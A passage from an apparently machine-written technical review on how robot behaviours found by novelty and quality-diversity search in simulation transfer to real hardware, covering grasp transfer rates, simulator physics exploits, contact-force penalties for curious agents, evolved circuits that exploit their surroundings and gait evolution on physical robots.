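The scores predicted transfer only weakly. The average correlation between a grasp's score and its success on the robot was 0.27, so the scores accounted for about 7% (0.27²) of the variation in outcomes. They predicted success better for the Schunk hand than for the two-finger grippers. Huber and colleagues suggest that the simulator's contact model overestimates how well grasps work when two fingers press from opposite sides.

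Even a weak predictor can help pick the best few grasps from a large archive. On the Franka arm, random picks from the ME-scs archives succeeded 44% of the time. The five grasps with the highest scores succeeded 60% of the time, while the five with the lowest scores still succeeded 38% of the time.

The researchers then ran a second search, starting from the existing archive and measuring performance by the combined test score. The five best grasps succeeded 84% of the time. In simulation, such grasps worked under nearly every random change, so most of the remaining failures probably had causes that the randomization did not cover.

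The 84% comes from a single arm, and Huber and colleagues do not give the number of attempts. Five attempts cannot produce 84%, so they must have repeated the grasps or used several objects. If the result was 21 successes in 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 95%. The figure also covers only the most robust grasps, so the transfer ratio for the whole archive is likely to be lower.

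Domain randomization is better at removing fragile grasps than at removing physics exploits. Suppose a gripper can enter a cube because the engine handles their collision shapes badly. Moving the cube by 5 mm or raising its friction does not fix this error, so the gripper may enter the cube in all 100 repeats and earn a perfect score. Randomization can expose an exploit only if it disturbs the error the exploit depends on. Huber and colleagues think varying the distribution of mass could identify many bad grasps, but they consider doing so realistically an open problem.

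The same group later searched only for the position and orientation of the hand, and left the movement of the arm to a motion planner that avoided the object and the table (Huber, Hélénon and colleagues, 2024, *Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity*). They discarded any grasp in which the hand and object overlapped at the start, ranked the rest by a similar randomized score, and tried the best ones on four objects. The two-finger gripper succeeded 95% of the time and a four-fingered Allegro hand 72%.

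The Allegro hand often failed to lift a power drill because some of its two-finger grips were too weak, but it had no trouble with the other objects. Its 72% therefore depends on how many attempts involved the drill. The researchers had also removed high-scoring grasps that would have hit the table. These results show that grasps carefully selected from a diverse archive can transfer well. They are not a second measurement of the 34%, which came from grasps that had not been selected this way.

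### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Domain randomization requires researchers to guess which parts of the simulator are inaccurate. The transferability approach instead uses a few tests on the real robot to learn which behaviours the simulator gets wrong.

Mouret and colleagues tested gaits found in simulation on a small four-legged robot. The robot had eight motors, but only two numbers determined its gait. The search rewarded the distance covered in 10 seconds and did not reward novelty. In ten searches that used only the simulator, the best gaits covered an average of 1.29 m in simulation and 0.41 m in reality. The standard deviation of the real distance was 0.43 m, so some gaits transferred fairly well while others hardly moved the robot. The researchers blame the shortfall on inaccurate simulation of slipping feet and the sensitivity of unstable gaits to small errors.

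With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map nearly the whole range of gaits. They made 5,500 runs in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four regions of fast gaits, while the real one had a single important region. The two maps agreed around only one of the simulated peaks, where many gaits covered more than 0.9 m in both simulation and reality. The simulator was accurate enough to find a good gait, but a search based only on simulated distance could leave the region where the simulator was accurate.

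The transferability approach searches for gaits in simulation. After every 20 rounds of selection, the researchers try one gait on the robot and measure how much its real path differs from the simulated one. A simple statistical model uses these measurements to predict the mismatch for untested gaits, comparing gaits by distance covered, average body height and final heading. The search then looks for gaits with both a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch.

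In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2013) report a gait, found with 11 tests on the robot, that walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The method gave up some speed for predictability, missing gaits of about 1.5 m that existed both in simulation and on the robot.

The method could also screen out exploits that launch the robot into the air, without anyone fixing the physics engine. Mouret and colleagues note that simulated robots often jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A model that takes body height as an input can learn to rate every gait above a certain height as unreliable. But it learns this from measurements, so someone may first have to run a few of the exploits on hardware. In the quadruped experiment, the researchers always tested the gait that differed most from the rest. This is a sensible way to gather information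 with a light, inexpensive robot but would be riskier with a stiff industrial arm.

### The edges of a novelty archive

Cully and Mouret combined the transferability approach with a form of novelty search. Each gait of their six-legged robot lasted 3 seconds and scored as novel if it ended far from the endpoints of its 15 nearest neighbours. The search also favoured gaits that left the robot facing along its path and had a small predicted mismatch between simulation and reality. After 60 tests on the robot and about two and a half hours, a typical archive contained 375 gaits that led to different places.

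The researchers ran 30 gaits from each of five such archives on the robot. The median distance between the simulated and real endpoints was 13.5 cm. The tested gaits covered paths of about 20 to 60 cm, so the error was large for the short ones. Part of the error came from the robot's camera-based position estimates and from loose joints. Every archive also contained a few gaits that ended very far from their predicted endpoints. The researchers had picked the gait with the smallest predicted mismatch in each area, so a random sample would probably have done worse. They estimate that 100 to 150 gaits in a typical archive were usable.

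An earlier stage of the experiment, run only in simulation and without the transferability approach, gives more direct evidence about novelty. Most areas contained many well-behaved gaits. But Cully and Mouret observe that most behaviours in the areas furthest from the start, and in those directly to the robot's sides, exploited simulator inaccuracies to make movements that would be impossible in reality.

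Such gaits would receive high novelty scores, because their endpoints lie beyond the edge of the archive and have no close neighbours. The observation also partly fills a gap in the published case reports, which contain no clear physics exploit from a diversity search.

These behaviours may also have survived because the places at the edge were hard to reach, so the search found few better gaits to replace them. In easier areas, an exploit had to compete with ordinary walking. Novelty may have led the search to the edge, where the lack of competition may have kept the exploits in the archive. Cully and Mouret did not count the exploits, describe how they worked or try them on the physical robot.

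Plain novelty search reached a larger area in simulation than the paper's own method, but a larger archive does not necessarily mean a more capable robot. The comparison involved no hardware, so it is unclear how much of the extra area, if any, came from simulator errors.

Cully and colleagues later avoided having to check an archive in advance. They treated the speeds in their map of 13,000 gaits as uncertain predictions. The robot tried the most promising gait, measured its speed and adjusted the predictions for similar gaits. It stopped when a measured speed exceeded 90% of the best remaining prediction. An undamaged robot typically needed only three attempts. The resulting gaits had a median speed of 0.32 m/s, against 0.24 m/s for a standard hand-designed gait.

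An archive can therefore be useful even if many of its entries are wrong, as long as the robot can discard them easily. The robot tried very few of the gaits, however, so we don't know what proportion would transfer, either for the map as a whole or for its stranger entries, such as elbow walking.

### Correcting a motion after a miss

Many replays fail by a small amount, and the robot can then use the archive to correct its motion. Kim and colleagues did this with a Baxter that threw a ball and moved a joystick. Each motion in their archive had a few parameters, such as the position and speed of each joint at the end of the movement. After a miss, the program looked at similar motions in the archive to estimate how each parameter changed the result. It then calculated the correction

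Δp = J⁻¹e,

where e is the remaining distance to the target in each direction, J describes how the result changes with the parameters, and Δp is the change to make.

Suppose the ball lands 10 cm short. If an extra 0.1 radians per second at the elbow carries the ball 5 cm further in similar throws, the robot should add 0.2 radians per second. The robot repeats this correction until it hits the target, which usually takes a few attempts.

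Correcting a motion based on its neighbours works if the simulator is wrong by a similar amount for all of them. For example, a ball may always land a little short because the real motors are slower. If a motion works only because of a contact error, its neighbours probably depend on the same error, so a correction based on them is of little use. A diverse archive helps here because the robot can try a completely different motion instead.

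Transfer to more recent robots can be far better than 34% when the robots are trained for a task and receive feedback as they move. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to choose where a robot should touch an object, and left the details of the contact to a separate controller. Without retraining, the robot pushed most of the letter-shaped objects to their targets in all 10 attempts. In a harder task, where it used the surroundings to help reposition an object, it succeeded in 88% of 25 attempts. The paper attributes these failures mainly to errors in visual tracking.

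Walking can transfer well too. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and then ran the policy on the real robot without changes. Lee says the approach works less well for many other tasks.

The difference from 34% cannot be attributed entirely to novelty, because the tasks differed and so did the feedback. The grasping robots repeated fixed motions without feedback, while the pushing robot could see where its object was. A fair comparison would use the same simulator, robot, objects and feedback for novelty-driven and task-driven searches.

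### Failing to transfer and causing harm

The transfer ratio measures whether a behaviour still works, not how much force the robot applies. A gripper that closes on empty air counts as a failure, and so does one that rams a can. A gripper that scrapes hard along the table but picks up the object counts as a success.

About 4,700 of the grasps in the 2023 experiment failed on the real robots. The only physical harm Huber and colleagues mention is that some softer objects changed shape after repeated handling. This suggests that most failures were mild. A slip or a miss puts little load on a robot, and a dropped object may fall only a short distance.

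But the researchers recorded success and failure, not contact forces or wear, so smaller effects could have gone unreported. The choice of robot probably helped as well, since Baxter made 95% of the attempts and has springs in its joints that soften collisions. The same archive could have produced more violent contacts on a stiffer arm.

*Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) shows how much hardware can affect a policy's performance on a real robot, although its experiment did not involve novelty search. A policy trained in simulation with domain randomization had to lift objects from a real table that was 6 mm higher than expected. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and made a safety stop in 53.3%. With a compliant gripper, the same policy lifted the object in 63.3% and made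 a safety stop in 16.7%.

The difference in stiffness probably explains this. If the policy sends the fingertips to the expected surface, 6 mm below the real one, an arm with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m presses on the table with 30 N. Adding a gripper with a stiffness of 500 N/m lowers the combined stiffness to about 455 N/m and the force to 2.7 N.

The two grippers also differed in how they failed. If no trial counted as both a lift and a safety stop, stops made up 84% of the rigid gripper's failures but only 45% of the compliant gripper's. The same policy, with the same error about the table, can fail mostly by straining against the surface or mostly by missing the object, depending on the gripper. A safety stop is meant to halt the robot before damage occurs, so it does not imply damage.

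Researchers often add such protection before they try a simulated policy on hardware. *Learning to Centralize Dual-Arm Assembly* describes two robot arms that learned in simulation to put a peg into a hole. For the real tests, the researchers limited torque, speed and stiffness to avoid large forces. These limits made the real robots behave less like the simulated ones, which could lower the success rate. When such limits are in place, a lack of reported damage may be due more to them than to the behaviours being safe.

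Contact forces are among the least reliable results of a simulation, so recording them there is a poor way to predict harm. For robots that must press on objects while working, *TDC* (2026) separates the direction of a force from its size. Its policy learns the directions in simulation because they carry over to the real robot. A human operator sets the stiffness and the target force on the hardware, because the right values depend too much on details that the simulator gets wrong. This suggests that a simulated archive may show the direction in which a finger will push but is a poor guide to the size of the force.

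A simulator can also make a dangerous behaviour look safe. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small wheeled rover that steered by camera. They searched for patches of image noise that would make the rover leave a marked track, rewarding large changes in steering and small patches rather than novelty. They tested 60 of the resulting patches once each on the real rover and compared each run with two simulated runs.

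The real rover left the track in 43 of its 60 runs. Each of these failures appears in two comparisons, making 86 in total. The simulated rover stayed on the track in 28 of those, so the simulator missed about a third of the real failures. Simulated failures were much more reliable predictors than simulated successes, as 58 of the 61 matched a real failure. When the simulated rover completed its lap, the real rover still left the track in 28 of 59 comparisons, or 47%.

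The shape of the track, rather than faulty physics, may explain some of these misses. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, so the real rover had less room to recover. A run counted as a failure if the rover lost the track, whether or not it hit anything.

The grasping experiment could not have revealed errors of this kind, because Huber and colleagues replayed only motions that had succeeded in simulation. Screening a novelty archive for rough behaviour has the same problem. Removing every motion with a hard simulated impact would make hardware tests safer, but some of the remaining motions could still hit the real table hard.

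## Controlled experiments on curiosity, contact force and hazard

Researchers who replay motions on hardware usually record whether the motion works, not how hard the robot hits things. Huang and colleagues trained a robot hand on different combinations of task reward, curiosity reward and a penalty for sudden contact, and measured how hard the fingers struck a block with each combination. Later experiments have changed what earns the curiosity reward, but few measured force.

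### A penalty for sudden force

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers, 24 degrees of freedom, and 20 motors that pull on tendons. Huang and colleagues chose it partly because the tendons make it prone to wear. They used a MuJoCo model and a physical hand, each with a single block within reach.

In symbols, the impact at each time step is

m = max(0, f_next − f_now),

where f is the force on a fingertip sensor. At 20 steps a second, a finger that builds up to 5 N evenly over a second has no impact above 0.25 N.

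No robot can touch an object without some impact, so the penalty is tiny for light contact and rises steeply around 2 N:

penalty = m × (1 − a), with a = 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2))).

| Increase in force in one step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.25 N | 0.007 |
| 1 N | 0.12 |
| 2 N | 1.0 |
| 3 N | 2.6 |
| 5 N | 5.0 |

Reaching 5 N in one step therefore incurs a penalty of 5.0, while twenty steps of 0.25 N incur about 0.15 in total. The researchers wanted *a* to reflect the probability of damage, but had too little damage data to estimate it.

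The penalty also does not measure total force. A finger that adds 0.25 N at every step reaches 100 N after 20 seconds but accumulates a penalty of only 2.9, less than the penalty for a single 5 N tap. Huang's team acknowledge that they considered only impact, and suggest penalizing total force or motor torque as well.

### Curiosity without a task

The first experiment ran in simulation with no task reward. One agent was curious about dynamics. Fifteen neural networks predicted its next joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings, with five networks for each, and the agent received a reward for surprise. Over 500,000 training steps, its peak impact in each trial was typically between 5 and 15 N. Huang and colleagues conclude that this kind of curiosity is impractical on a real robot if the robot or its surroundings wear easily.

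Adding the penalty reduced peak forces to between 0 and 5 N, but the agent touched the block only a little and explored unusual hand poses instead. A hand with so many joints can move in many unpredictable ways in empty air, where it incurs no penalty.

They then trained an agent that was curious about the penalty itself. Five other networks predicted the size of the penalty, and the agent earned a reward when they predicted it poorly. It received this reward only if the penalty was above zero, so waving the fingers in the air earned nothing. For any contact, the combined reward was

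a′ × surprise − (1 − a′) × penalty,

where a′ is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones.

Suppose a contact has a surprise of 10. If the researchers had just added surprise and penalty, a 5 N blow would have earned a reward of 10 − 5 = 5. With one of the settings they used for a′, the same blow earns about −5 and a 1 N touch about 9.8. The agent is therefore rewarded for exploring light contact but not for finding out exactly how bad a hard blow is. Its peak forces also stayed between 0 and 5 N, and it touched the block gently more often than the agent that was curious about dynamics.

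Peak impact per trial depends partly on how often the hand touches something, because more touches give more chances of a hard one. The researchers also left out trials with no impact. Some of the drop for the agent that was curious about dynamics may therefore come from touching less often rather than more gently. This is less of a concern for the agent that was curious about the penalty, because it kept touching the block.

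### Pressing an ordinary block and a fragile one

In the next task, the hand earned a reward of 1 for pressing the block with more than 5 N. Huang and colleagues trained it in simulation five times with each combination of rewards, using different random seeds. With only the task reward, the hand learned quickly but hit the block hard. With the task reward and the penalty, it learned to avoid all contact.

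The penalty table explains why. An untrained hand bumps into things abruptly, and a 3 N bump incurs a penalty of 2.6 with no reward. Even a successful press scores 1 − 5 = −4 if the hand makes it in a single step. A gradual press over one second would score about +0.85, but the hand has to make a long series of small movements before it first receives that reward. Avoiding the block scores zero, which is better than nearly everything the hand has tried.

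Rewarding curiosity about dynamics did not solve the problem, because the hand could earn that reward without touching the block. The hand also failed to learn the task with Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues' curiosity method. Curiosity about the penalty worked because it rewarded light touches, which brought the fingers to the block and made it possible to discover the task reward. The hand then learned about as quickly as it had without a penalty, and it pressed gently.

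The researchers also tried a fragile block, which counted as broken if any impact exceeded 3 N. Breaking it ended the trial with a reward of −0.5, and success earned 5. The hand could still succeed in as little as a tenth of a second by raising the force in two steps of just over 2.5 N. Agents with only the task reward never learned to do this, because they broke the block a few times and then avoided it.

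Until the block breaks, an agent can't learn from the task reward that a lighter touch is safer. Touches of 1 N and 2.9 N both receive zero reward, but their penalties are 0.12 and 2.5. Agents with the penalty did better on the fragile block, and those that were also curious about the penalty learned fastest.

Breakage therefore made the task-driven agents too cautious rather than reckless. All the agents had a task reward, so the experiment does not show whether an agent driven only by curiosity would have kept breaking the block because the result was interesting.

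### The same rewards on the physical hand

Huang and colleagues trained the physical hand three times with each combination of rewards on both pressing tasks, for 25,000 steps or about 21 minutes each time. They raised the learning rate tenfold to compensate for the shorter training. The curiosity rewards started only after 8,000 steps, so they affected the hand for about 14 minutes. The block was foam with a force sensor attached. Its fragility was again defined by a scoring rule, which ended the trial when an impact exceeded 3 N, whether or not the foam was damaged.

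The results were similar to those in simulation. The agent curious about the penalty learned faster than the others to press the block, and its impacts were lower than those of the agent with only the task reward. It was also the most consistent on the fragile task. The agent curious about dynamics kept exploring the hand's complicated motion and struggled to learn even the ordinary task.

The researchers ran the experiment without a task only in simulation, so the ranges of 5 to 15 N and 0 to 5 N were not tested on the physical hand. For the physical hand, they plotted impact only for successful presses by two agents, the one with just the task reward and the one that was curious about the penalty. The other agents did not learn the task. Three physical runs are few, but their agreement with five simulated runs makes the ranking more believable.

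The force figures are also approximate. The physical fingertips measured pressure, which the researchers rescaled to match the range of the simulated sensors. MuJoCo's forces may be too low, since in Acosta and colleagues' cube tosses its impacts were softer than real ones.

### Curiosity is not the only cause of hard contact

In the simulated experiment without a task, two agents had the same curiosity reward but only one had the penalty, so the penalty caused the drop in peak impact. The two agents with a penalty differed in what they were curious about, which explains why one of them touched the block more.

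The experiment doesn't show that curiosity caused the hard impacts, because every agent in it was curious. The other experiments suggest that hard contact is common without curiosity. The simulated hand hit the block hard when it had only a task reward. Huang and colleagues report that agents on the physical hand often hit the block with more than 5 N, whether they used Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues' curiosity method or moved at random. They don't give separate figures for the two, so it is unclear whether the curious agents hit harder.

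The paper also notes that agents trained only to maximize a task reward often settle on very fast movements, because nothing in the reward discourages speed. A hand that moves fast and isn't penalized for force may therefore hit hard, whatever else its designers reward.

How far these results apply to other robots depends on the source of the force. A finger is light, and the result of a command usually appears within a step or two. An arm swinging at full speed carries much more energy, and a legged robot may make the mistake that causes a fall half a second before it hits the ground. The learning algorithm must then connect the impact with a much earlier action. It also has far fewer falls than finger taps to learn from, so a penalty that works for the hand in 21 minutes could take far longer to teach a robot not to fall.

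The block also offered little variety, and the hand could not earn reward by throwing it somewhere new, as the arm in the cube example could under novelty search. Sensors covered only the fingertips, so a blow from the back of a finger would not have counted. The tendency to avoid contact probably generalizes better than the figures in newtons. It requires only that early contact is clumsy, that the penalty comes before the reward, and that doing nothing is not penalized. These conditions are common when a robot learns to handle objects.

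### Curiosity about touch

More recent methods encourage contact without always controlling its force. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, trained a simulated gripper with no task reward. Several networks predicted what the gripper would see, what it would feel and its internal state. The reward was a weighted sum of their disagreements:

reward = w_vision × D_vision + w_touch × D_touch + w_state × D_state.

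When the weight for touch was zero, the gripper rarely handled the object. A positive weight greatly increased the share of time the gripper spent grasping. With four objects on the table, curiosity about touch alone led the gripper to concentrate on roughly one, and adding vision raised this to about two.

This agrees with two earlier results. Huang's robot hand explored poses in the air when it was rewarded for curiosity about dynamics and penalized for impact, and Baker and colleagues' agents moved boxes less when their measure of novelty covered more than the boxes' positions. A robot can satisfy broad curiosity by moving its own body, whereas a reward specifically for touch sends it towards objects, where it can also do damage.

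Iten and colleagues had the data to measure this, since the gripper's sensors recorded a map of pressure and sideways force. They report time spent grasping and later success at picking up and placing an object, but not peak force. They say that curiosity about contact does not by itself keep forces safe, and they tested no fragile objects. They also describe an earlier method, by Vulin and colleagues, that rewards a robot when its accumulated contact force passes a threshold. Because force is part of that method's objective, it would be a good one to test for rough handling.

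Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, reward a robot hand for new combinations of finger and object surface. If a finger has touched a region n times before, another touch has a weight of

1/√(n + 1).

The first touch has a weight of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. A touch counts once its force exceeds 0.01 N, about the weight of a one-gram object. A fingertip that brushes a surface therefore gets the same exploration reward as one that slams into it, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages harder contact.

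The hand also had a task reward. With the combined rewards, it succeeded 86% of the time on average across seven simulated tasks, compared with 58% for the task reward alone and 56% for a method that rewarded surprising contact forces. Liu and colleagues attribute the last method's poor result to sudden force spikes and contact that constantly starts and stops, which make force hard to predict. If some of those spikes are contact errors in the simulator, rewarding surprising force would encourage the hand to trigger them, for the same reason that a curiosity reward encourages an agent to launch a cube.

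They then transferred a trained policy to a real arm and hand. It exposed a target object among clutter in 23 of 30 trials and moved it to the goal in 10. A policy trained on the task reward alone exposed the object in 11 trials and moved it to the goal in 1. The trials measured success but not force or damage, and the exploration had taken place in simulation.

*PlayPolicy* (2026) argues that curiosity rewards do not steer a robot towards the safe, object-centred contact that skilled manipulation needs, and uses recordings of human play instead. The criticism fits Huang's experiments, but it applies more to general curiosity rewards than to rewards designed around contact.

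Researchers do measure force when a robot has a task. *FORGE* (2024) trained robots for tasks with a lot of contact and penalized excessive force. Policies that could sense force kept it low with both compliant and stiff arm controllers. Policies without force sensing often exceeded the 7.5 N limit when the controller was stiff. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) includes more hardware testing, with 1,600 fragile peg-in-hole insertions on a real Franka arm. Adding a curiosity reward to experiments like these and recording the same forces would give a better estimate of the reward's effect than counting grasps.

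### Hazard zones and human preferences

Some researchers change the meaning of "interesting" by asking people which behaviours they prefer. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, start with LSD, an unsupervised skill discovery method that rewards an agent for learning skills that take it far through the space of possible states. They add a reward learned from human preferences:

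total reward = skill discovery reward + α × preference reward.

To learn the preference reward, a person looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. If the reward model gives them totals R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will pick the first with probability

e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the choices. A higher α makes the skills follow the preferences more closely but reduces their variety.

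In the main test, a point moved around a flat circular room that contained four hazardous areas. LSD learned skills that crossed the whole room, including the hazards, while the new method covered most of the room and avoided them. A controller that wasn't told where the hazards were then used each set of skills to reach 1,000 random goals. It reached 99.5% of them with LSD's skills, at an average hazard cost of 12.0, and 98.5% with the new skills, at an average hazard cost of 6.7, which is 44% lower.

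The hazards in this experiment were only marked areas on the floor, and the point hit nothing and could not break. Most of the preferences came from a formula that subtracted 1 whenever the point was inside a hazardous area, so the result mainly shows that a skill discovery method can learn such a rule from comparisons. In one test with human judgements, the authors made 1,400 comparisons in about an hour, and the results were similar but noisier. With only 40 simulated comparisons, the skills followed the preferences no better than the skills LSD found.

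The researchers also tested simulated wheeled and legged robots in a room with hazards. On the car and both legged robots, LSD hardly explored, so it received little hazard penalty. A low hazard penalty can therefore mean that a robot has learned to avoid danger or that it has barely moved, as with the hand that avoided the block. A fair comparison requires robots that explore about equally widely. The researchers deliberately let the robots pass through the room's walls for a penalty, so doing so was not clipping.

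People may also prefer behaviour that is hard on a robot. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) replaces comparisons with labels such as "running" or "irrelevant". Its simulated cheetah and one-legged hopper learned backflips because the researchers had defined flipping as a relevant skill. The researchers measured task scores and the range of skills, but not how hard the robots landed. Human guidance makes exploration gentler only if the people giving it care about gentleness and can see it.

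### Letting a model judge what is interesting

A model trained on images and text can replace the human judge. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) uses one to discourage a simulated cheetah from flipping over. The method multiplies the reward from METRA, a skill discovery method that favours states many time steps apart, by a score. The score is 1 if CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rates the current image as closer to "agent stands normally" than to "agent flips over", and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets no reward for reaching new places upside down.

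The cheetah flipped in more than 70% of trials under METRA alone and least often when the score was added. Both versions reached a similar range of positions, so the lower flip rate was not due to the robot staying still. With another method, which learned from example videos, the cheetah still flipped in more than 35% of trials. That method's classifier had distinguished good behaviour from bad by the colour of the ground rather than the robot's posture.

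Yang and colleagues also varied the strength and accuracy of the score. The cheetah flipped more often when upside-down states earned half or 80% of the usual reward instead of none. It also flipped more often as the researchers randomly reversed more of CLIP's judgements, while the range of positions stayed nearly the same. These results are good evidence that the judgements changed the behaviour, even with only three runs per condition. However, flips are a stand-in for damage, and the researchers did not record landing forces. A robot could fall heavily without flipping, or flip onto a soft floor without harm.

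In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) show GPT-4 pairs of images from a simulated environment and ask the more general question of which is more interesting. They then train a reward model on the answers. The agent combines this reward with disagreement between its predictive networks. It first seeks interesting situations, then gives more weight to disagreement once it has found one.

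In the SENSEI experiments, a robot arm faced a simulated desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. An agent that relied on disagreement alone mostly stretched its arm, while one using random network distillation mostly hit buttons in the middle of the desk. SENSEI handled most objects more often than either. The researchers recorded interactions and task rewards over three runs but did not measure force or damage.

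They suggest in their impact statement that more meaningful exploration is "potentially safer", since aimless movement can cause damage. Their experiment doesn't test this. An arm that opens drawers makes more contact than one that stretches in empty space, and a still image of an open drawer doesn't show how hard the arm pulled it. A video would help show speed but might not show the force of a grip. Asking for the more interesting image also doesn't rule out simulator errors, since an image of a block hanging in mid-air might well be chosen.

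*Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo et al., 2025) adds a check before the robot moves. GPT-4o describes the objects on a table, proposes an arrangement that the robot has not produced before, and plans how to reach it. A separate GPT-4o step then checks whether the plan is impossible or likely to leave objects unstable. For example, it can reject a plan to put a cup on a full tray and suggest clearing the tray first.

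The method worked on both simulated and real tabletops. The entropy of the visited states was 4.1 to 7.8 times as high as with reinforcement learning methods. Entropy here measures the variety of the states the robot explored and does not measure harm. The robot's fixed set of skills, such as placing one object beside or on top of another, also provides part of the protection. GPT-4o can choose a strange arrangement of objects, but it cannot make the robot slam a cup into the table unless someone has included that skill.

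## Robots that explore on hardware or run self-discovered skills

Several teams have run searches on physical machines, where robots cannot score well by exploiting simulator errors. The searches still produced unplanned effects, and some of the robots fell and needed help. However, the researchers had usually ruled out the most dangerous motions in advance and seldom published counts of falls, hard contacts or repairs.

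### Circuits that used their surroundings

Electronics provides clear examples because a search can test thousands of designs on a real chip. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip was a grid of simple logic cells that a computer could rewire, and the search used 100 of them. Thompson provided no clock or outside components for timing the tones, although each cell responds within a few nanoseconds and one cycle of the faster tone lasts a tenth of a millisecond.

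To test a design, the computer wired up the cells, played ten half-second tones and compared the average output voltages for the two frequencies. Each test took five seconds, so running 5,000 generations of 50 designs took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find which mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suggests they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer designing with logic gates would not have used either effect, and a simulator that modelled only the gates' logic would not have included either one.

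Thompson's circuit worked throughout the 10 °C range in which it evolved and made occasional errors outside it. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues describe a more fragile circuit that worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of that particular chip.

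The radio that evolved in place of an oscillator got its high score partly from a reward for amplification. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, explain that random circuits of ten transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the 25 kHz target. Some other circuits amplified radio signals, which stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn high scores.

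Other circuits depended on the laboratory equipment. Some used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and stopped working without it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell also report that simulated copies of the oscillators failed to oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit. A search in that simulator would have missed designs that worked in hardware.

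A gait evolved on a real robot could similarly come to depend on the pull of a power cable or the play in a worn gear. It might then fail when someone removed the cable or replaced the gear.

Thompson's search selected circuits by their task scores, and the tricks they used harmed nothing. He had picked a chip that no configuration could damage, because all its internal connections ran one way and two outputs could never be joined. The search could therefore try about 250,000 designs without him checking any of them first. Robots lack this protection, since their motors can drive a leg into the floor or into the robot's own body.

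Unexpected behaviour on a real robot can also be harmless. Lehman and colleagues describe how Watson and Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Some robots reversed into the light, and others spun their way towards it. Spinning looked inefficient, but it still worked at high motor speeds, tolerated differences between individual robots and made the robots less likely to get stuck in corners.

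### Evolving gaits on a physical robot

Legged robots are easier to damage. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, evolved gaits on DyRET, a 5.5 kg four-legged robot that can change the length of its legs. The search rewarded speed and stability, not novelty. In each trial, the robot walked 1.5 m forwards and then back to its starting point. A trial took at most about a minute, including preparation.

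Nygaard and colleagues ran two experiments of 192 trials each, one at the motors' normal voltage and one at a lower voltage. They report that someone had to step in every one to five minutes because the robot had fallen or come too close to the edge of the test area. If every trial took a full minute, each experiment would have needed roughly 40 to 190 interventions. They do not say how many of these followed falls, or how many motors wore out or parts broke.

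These figures come from a search that already had several protections:

- The robot used a crawling gait that lifted one leg at a time and leaned away from it.
- One adjustable setting made the feet land at a shallower angle, which reduced the impact of each step.
- The stability score penalized jolts as well as tilting.
- A cap limited the commanded speed to 10 m per minute, because the robot might otherwise damage itself by attempting an unrealistic speed.

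Without the cap, the longest step at the highest frequency would have given a commanded speed of 36 m per minute. The cap ruled out about 41% of the possible combinations of step length and frequency.

A change in the hardware can also make a safe gait less safe. The researchers took five gaits evolved at the normal voltage and ran each ten times at both that voltage and a lower one, which cut the motors' speed and torque by about 20%. At the lower voltage, the fastest gait lost 38% of its speed and its stability score was 17% worse. Unstable gaits stumbled and missed steps. A robot that learned a fast gait on a full battery could therefore have trouble with it as the battery ran down.

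The group moved the search into simulation for a later experiment. In *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion*, Nordmoen, Nygaard and colleagues (2019) list wear, breakage and the small number of trials among the drawbacks of evolving gaits on hardware. They simulated about 50,000 trials for each of two controllers, then tested evolved gaits on the real DyRET. To avoid straining the robot unnecessarily, they gave all four legs the same movement and allowed it to walk only forwards or backwards.

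They also avoided scoring gaits by speed, because speed often rewards a robot for sprinting and then falling. Their score was

distance × (1 + stability),

where stability is 1 for a robot that never tilts and 0 for one that tilts by 20 degrees or more. A robot that covers 2 m without tilting scores 4, while one that covers the same distance with a large tilt scores 2.

### Five hours of skill discovery on a quadruped

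URSA, the quality-diversity method introduced in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, comes much closer to a diversity search on hardware. The researchers ran it on a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and collected five hours of data.

URSA describes a skill by its average features over time. If the features were foot contacts, for example, the skill (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) could mean that the left feet touch the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, as in a limp. In the main experiment, URSA compared skills by two numbers that a neural network produced by compressing the joint angles and body height, rather than by hand-picked features.

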